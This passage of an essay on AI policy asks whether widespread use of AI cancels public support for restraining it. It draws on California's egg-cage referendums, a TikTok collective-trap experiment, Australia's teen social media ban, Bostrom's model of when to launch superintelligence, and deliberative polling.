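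States have also passed laws aimed at the technology. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, Governor Hochul signed a version of Bores's bill that December after negotiating changes that weakened it. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither slows development.

Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Blocking state laws was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey of voters. But when Annenberg asked who should take the lead in regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states. Many people evidently want national rules and would not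 accept an end to state rules with nothing in their place.

On 29 September 2026 Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll released the next day, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

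## Whether using a technology cancels a vote to restrain it

Most Americans want AI restrained, and most have used it. Those who would discount the polls think the use undercuts the polling. Their argument is about whether there is a democratic mandate, meaning public backing that gives a government good grounds to act, shown by votes, stable opinion or considered judgement. It runs roughly like this:

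1. People who use a technology choose it freely and know what they are choosing.
2. Because they choose it, they must be better off than if it did not exist.
3. People who are better off with a technology do not really want the law to restrain it.
4. When people's choices conflict with what they tell a pollster, the government should go by their choices.

If all four are true, a poll in favour of restraint gives no mandate when most of the people polled are users.

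Many chatbot users make a free and informed choice to use AI, but some employees have to use it at work, and some people use it inside other products without noticing. The claim about restraint is mistaken because a product can be limited without being removed. Drivers benefit greatly from cars, and most want speed limits. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users of AI wanted nearly as much regulation as people who never used it.

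People seldom keep doing something that leaves them worse off, but their use of a technology doesn't show that they are better off because it exists. That inference overlooks the difference between consumer choice and citizen choice.

### Consumer choice and citizen choice

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made this distinction well known in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He asked his students about Mineral King, a remote valley in California's Sierra Nevada where Disney had planned a large ski resort. Few had been to the valley or wanted to camp there, but many said they would visit the resort if Disney built it. When Sagoff asked whether the government had been right to let Disney develop the valley, nearly all said no.

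Sagoff's explanation is that as consumers people ask what they would enjoy, and as citizens they ask what the country should do with the valley. A student who would ski at Mineral King can still think it should stay wild, so counting the skiers would not settle whether to build the resort.

The students in Sagoff's example could condemn the resort in a classroom without giving up a holiday, so the example doesn't show whether people would hold to such an opinion if it required a sacrifice. Californians, however, have voted twice on a rule that raised the price of their own food.

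### Californians banned the eggs they were buying

In November 2008, 63.5 percent of Californian voters approved Proposition 2, which from 2015 required farmers to give hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. Before the vote, cage-free and organic eggs made up less than a tenth of the state's egg sales. Retail scanner data cited in NC State (2022) put cage-free eggs at 14 percent of Californian egg consumption. Agricultural economists call this mismatch between votes and purchases the vote-buy gap.

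The same person can reasonably buy eggs from caged hens and vote to ban them. According to NC State, 40 million Californians eat about 12 billion eggs a year, or 300 each. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so a shopper who switches to cage-free eggs gets about one hen out of a cage. If those eggs cost a dollar more per dozen, the shopper pays an extra $25 a year. A ban would cost the shopper the same amount but change conditions for about 40 million hens. Someone who would pay $25 a year for the larger change but not for the smaller one should buy the cheaper eggs and vote for the ban.

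Californians also had a chance to reconsider after the first law took effect. Economists estimated that a dozen eggs then cost them between $0.48 and $1.08 more. In 2018 almost 63 percent voted for Proposition 12, which went further and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, including those raised in other states. The higher egg prices had not noticeably reduced support, though many voters may not have connected them with the earlier vote.

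Statewide figures cannot show that the same people bought caged eggs and voted against them, because some voters, such as vegans, buy no eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared each person's purchase with their vote, using real snacks and real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with ordinary eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Each group of participants then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for all its members. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

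In the control group, about 80 percent of those who had picked a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted to ban such snacks, according to *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the same experiment.

The researchers tested several explanations, including that some shoppers may not realise they are buying caged eggs. Clearer information about the eggs did seem to matter a little. Even with that information, the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free cookie's share of sales. An earlier study, *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010), also suggests that information matters. It found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland shops rose before the 2008 vote as newspapers covered the measure.

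The gap was wider in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people vote for restraint only because one ballot rarely decides anything. If that were so, the gap should have been wider in the larger groups, where each vote counted for less.

If people favored a ban because it helps more animals than one purchase does, the gap should also be wider in large groups, so the result doesn't support that explanation either. But even fifty cookies contain few eggs, so the experiment is a weak test of how people would vote on 40 million hens. Lusk concludes in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the gap is real but its cause is still unclear. He thinks people may have different preferences when they vote and when they shop.

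When the ban left only the more expensive cookies, between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. Lusk points out that egg producers fear this, because voters can force farmers to spend money they won't recover from shoppers. So a vote for restraint doesn't show that the voter has considered the cost to others.

California's rules have survived, although opponents keep challenging them in court. The US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 and turned away another challenge from pork producers in June 2025. The Trump administration then sued over the egg rules, arguing that they raised prices, according to DTN's *Trump DOJ Targets California Egg Laws* (2025). A judge dismissed the first version of the suit in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Fends Off Trump Administration Suit Over Egg Prices*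 (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports that the judge later let a new version proceed but allowed California to appeal first.

In December 2026 congressional negotiators left a measure to override Proposition 12 out of the Farm Bill. Humane World Action Fund, which campaigned against the measure, counts this as the fifth failed attempt in Congress since 2008 (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026). The pressure to undo the rules has come from producers and the federal government, while Californian voters have not reversed either of their decisions.

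### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

Californians who bought caged eggs may have been happy with them as food. Social media is a harder case for the argument that using a technology cancels a vote to restrain it, because some people who use social media would be better off if it did not exist. This can happen in a collective trap, where people use a product because others do but would prefer that nobody had it.

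Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among American college students. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. A computer then generated a random offer. Students who had asked for less than the offer could be chosen to deactivate and receive the full offer, while those who had asked for more kept their account. Asking for more than they needed would not have raised the payment, and might have made them miss an offer they would have accepted.

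The researchers then described a much larger study, in which all participating students at the university would deactivate their accounts together. They asked each student to choose between this and leaving things as they were, with money attached to one option or the other. The answers were very different, as the table shows.

| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
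| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participants had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would give up for everyone, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

These figures make it possible to work out how the average TikTok user ranks three situations. Set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. The student would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting alone is worse than that by $55, which makes it worth

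$$-24 - 55 = -79 \text{ dollars}$$

The student would prefer that nobody had TikTok, but cannot arrange that. Using it means losing $24, while being the only one without it means losing $79, so the student keeps using it. For Instagram, the corresponding losses are $6 and $53.

Over four weeks, TikTok's existence makes 100 such students $2,400 worse off in total, by their own valuation. An economist who looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that it makes them $5,500 better off, because each demands $55 to give it up.

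Students could have given similar answers because they disliked technology companies or phones in general, so the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps. Students wanted to keep map apps, both for themselves and for everyone else. When asked why they still used TikTok or Instagram, students most often described a fear of missing out.

The sample may exaggerate how common the trap is. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most participants were women. The researchers also asked Instagram users, hypothetically, whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Fifty-seven percent of the willing said yes, compared with 39 percent of the unwilling. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent (0.46 × 57 + 0.54 × 39), so a large minority of the Instagram users surveyed seem to be in the trap. Preferring a world without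 a platform is also different from wanting the government to ban it.

Chatbots probably fall somewhere between TikTok and maps. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the same help whether or not other people use one. But a student whose classmates all hand in essays polished by AI may use it mainly to keep up, and half of the employees in the Melbourne research feared being left behind without it. Researchers could repeat Bursztyn's experiment with chatbots to find out how much of their use comes from that fear. Until then, neither high use nor the TikTok result shows whether people are glad chatbots exist.

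### Australia's age limit for social media

A law can get everyone to stop using a technology at once, which no individual can arrange. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk large fines, while children and their parents face no penalty. In a YouGov poll in November 2024, shortly before parliament passed the law, 77 percent of Australians supported it.

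Most Australian adults use social media, so many supporters must have been users. But they supported restricting their children's use, not their own, so this is a weaker test of the argument than the Californian votes. Parents can also find it hard to act alone, because a child who is the only one forbidden to use Instagram may be left out of the class's plans.

The law has removed many accounts, but most teenagers still use social media. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. eSafety, the national regulator, found that more than 8 in 10 teenagers were still using social media after three months, and that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Parents had become less aware of what their children were doing.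 At six months, 85 percent of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media, according to Stanciuc's *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026).

The latest study is small, but its results are consistent with those of the others. Researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024. The researchers suggest that enforcement was limited and the age checks were easy to evade.

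The trap may explain why most teenagers stayed online, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily show that they reject the ban. If four in five classmates are still on Instagram, a 14-year-old who obeys the law is left out almost as much as one who quit alone before it. Australia's experience shows that a popular restraint can fail in practice, but not yet whether teenagers would be happier if nearly all of them left. The government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age and wants tougher enforcement, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

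### What the old and the sick lose by waiting

This does not answer a better argument for discounting the polls, which is that people may underrate benefits they have not had yet. Someone who will fall ill in five years does not yet know to ask for a cure, and most voters are healthy enough to wait. The people who would die during a delay are a minority at any one time, and many are too ill to campaign.

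The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about the dangers of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be in the interest of people now alive. He assumes that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well, and that it might kill everyone if it went badly.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

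$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The threshold is so high because the model assumes superintelligence would add so many years of life. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The model also offers only two options, launching now or never. Bostrom then considers letting people wait while researchers make the technology safer, and in that version the answer depends heavily on the person.

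Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death now, *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the danger shrinks (about 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). For someone with 40 years left, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *p*\* is about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, but the person would have about a 2 percent chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, so further waiting gains nothing. The table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies.

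| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | about 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | about 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | about 13 years |

An 80-year-old and a student who each cared only about living longer could agree on every fact about AI and still want very different laws. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But his model can also support restraint. The average person would want to wait nine years if the risk started at 50 percent, while everyone in the table would want to launch at once if it started at 5 percent. The disagreement is then about the size of the risk, which is an input to the model.

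Bostrom adds in a note that what people say they want may not match their self-interest. They may have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, care about a grandchild or future generations, misunderstand what is good for them, or say what sounds respectable. The last two are reasons to discount a poll answer, but concern for others is not, because an old woman who would forgo a cure to protect her grandchild is still saying what she wants.

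### What the model leaves out

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts mainly how long and how well people live, and leaves out most of what they care about. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that he cares about future generations and that most people would be appalled by how much risk they should accept under Bostrom's model. He guesses, without citing a survey, that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

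Bostrom does consider love for family. Grandparents may want a slower timetable for the sake of the young, while the young may want a faster one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He considers only people now alive, deliberately leaving future generations to later work, and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

Defenders of his approach have replied on internet forums that delay would gravely harm living people, including the parents of those who call for delay. They argue that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants, and cite falling birth rates and how little governments spend on the far future. At least one defender concedes that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

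Birth rates are weak evidence for this because, as with using a technology, a private choice doesn't show what someone thinks about a public question. A couple may stop at one child because housing is expensive and still be horrified by the idea of humanity ending. Surveys measure people's views more directly. Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two. When the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future, about three quarters thought so. People therefore seem to care about the far future, but their concern depends on whether they have been led to think about it.

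Haggstrom asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, though he thinks requiring everyone to agree would be too much. This treats the decision as one for citizens, since nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that other people have launched. Billions of people who have chosen to use a chatbot have not thereby consented to superintelligence. But a majority that votes for delay also decides for others, including patients who would rather take the risk, and Haggstrom does not say what the majority would owe them.

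### Early control, late evidence

Andreessen would deal with unreliable early polls by waiting to see whether people come to like AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty with waiting. While a technology is new, governments could change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

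The TikTok experiment measured, on a small scale, how dependence on a technology grows. Students needed to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but only $39 if other participants had also been asked to leave. Each new user makes it harder for the next person to do without the technology, so people use it partly because others already do. A government that waits for high adoption before it believes the polls will act when the technology is hardest to restrain.

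Collingridge's dilemma also gives a reason to be cautious about acting early. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Regulation may add paperwork without improving safety, or drive the work into secret programmes and less careful countries. He thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a superintelligent system to test but before they deploy it widely, so he advises moving quickly until that point and slowly afterwards ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But by then the companies and governments closest to success would also have the strongest reasons to continue.

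A country can still restrain a technology after long use, as Italy did when it passed a strict law on IVF after twenty years of use. People may also come to like a restraint once it is in place, just as they come to like technologies. The best-known example is Stockholm, which in January 2006 began a seven-month trial of a charge on cars entering or leaving the centre. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and that September 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, although most voters in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it. By 2011 around 70 percent of Stockholm's residents were in favour.

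The transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who helped design the scheme, found that many people who had come to support the charge believed they had always supported it. So people's memories of their earlier opinions are poor evidence of whether a technology or a rule changed their minds.

Smokers' views changed in a similar way after Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed the same smokers before and after the ban, and found that their support for a complete ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 percent in about a year, even though the law had inconvenienced them.

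If AI spreads freely and most people are glad of it in 2046, that will not prove that restraint in 2026 would have been a mistake. People might have been just as glad of a slower path, because in both cases they would be judging the world they had grown used to, and few would have a clear idea of the alternative. Results such as lives saved, jobs lost and accidents avoided are better evidence of which choice was right. Stockholm's voters had such evidence because they could compare traffic before, during and after the trial.

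### What would make a mandate sturdier

A single poll taken in the week of an AI scandal is poor grounds for a law. Asking the same question in the same words every few months, including after good news such as a new drug, would help. The question should name what people would give up, as Quinnipiac's did when it mentioned slower development. If support for a rule holds for several years while use doubles, that support is hard to dismiss as fear of the unfamiliar. Pollsters should also keep reporting users' answers separately, since a rule that most users accept is less likely to lose support once everyone is a user.

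Deliberative polls try to make people's answers better informed, which repeating a question does not do. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, which starts by surveying a random sample of the public. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same questions again. The change in their answers indicates how public opinion might shift if people had time to consider the matter.

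In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University used the method on AI, bringing together 1,545 people from the United States, Germany, Spain and Brazil to discuss chatbots online. Participants became slightly more positive about AI and were willing to let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta paid for the event and had an interest in its subject, and the questions covered how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should slow down.

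In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 took part. They broadly favoured making platforms verify who was advertising and share responsibility for losses, and parliament passed rules along these lines that July. The rules left ordinary users free to make pictures with AI. A deliberative poll on slowing the most powerful AI systems would be harder to run fairly, because experts disagree so much about the risk. Participants would need to hear from experts who disagree, such as Bostrom and Haggstrom, and from patients.

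A vote has more authority than either kind of poll, because everyone can take part and the result has consequences. Stockholm's sequence is worth copying where possible: a restraint with an end date, published measurements, and then a vote on whether to keep the restraint. Such a trial suits rules that a government can reverse, such as a licensing scheme or a limit on AI in schools. It can't test the decision to launch a superintelligence, because if the launch went badly, there might be no one left to vote.

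People are also more likely to keep supporting rules that spare the uses they value. The exceptions to American drug law gave dying patients earlier access to medicines but kept the general requirement for proof. A law on AI could likewise leave everyday chatbots and medical research tools alone but require independent tests before a company trains or releases a much more capable system.

Exempting medical uses would also address part of Bostrom's concern for the old and the sick. He notes that if ordinary medicine or more limited AI cut death rates, it would make sense to wait longer for superintelligence. In the example with a starting risk of 50 percent, halving the average person's yearly risk of death would lengthen the best delay from about 9 years to about 15. A government that wants public support for a long pause therefore has good reason to fund medical research during it.
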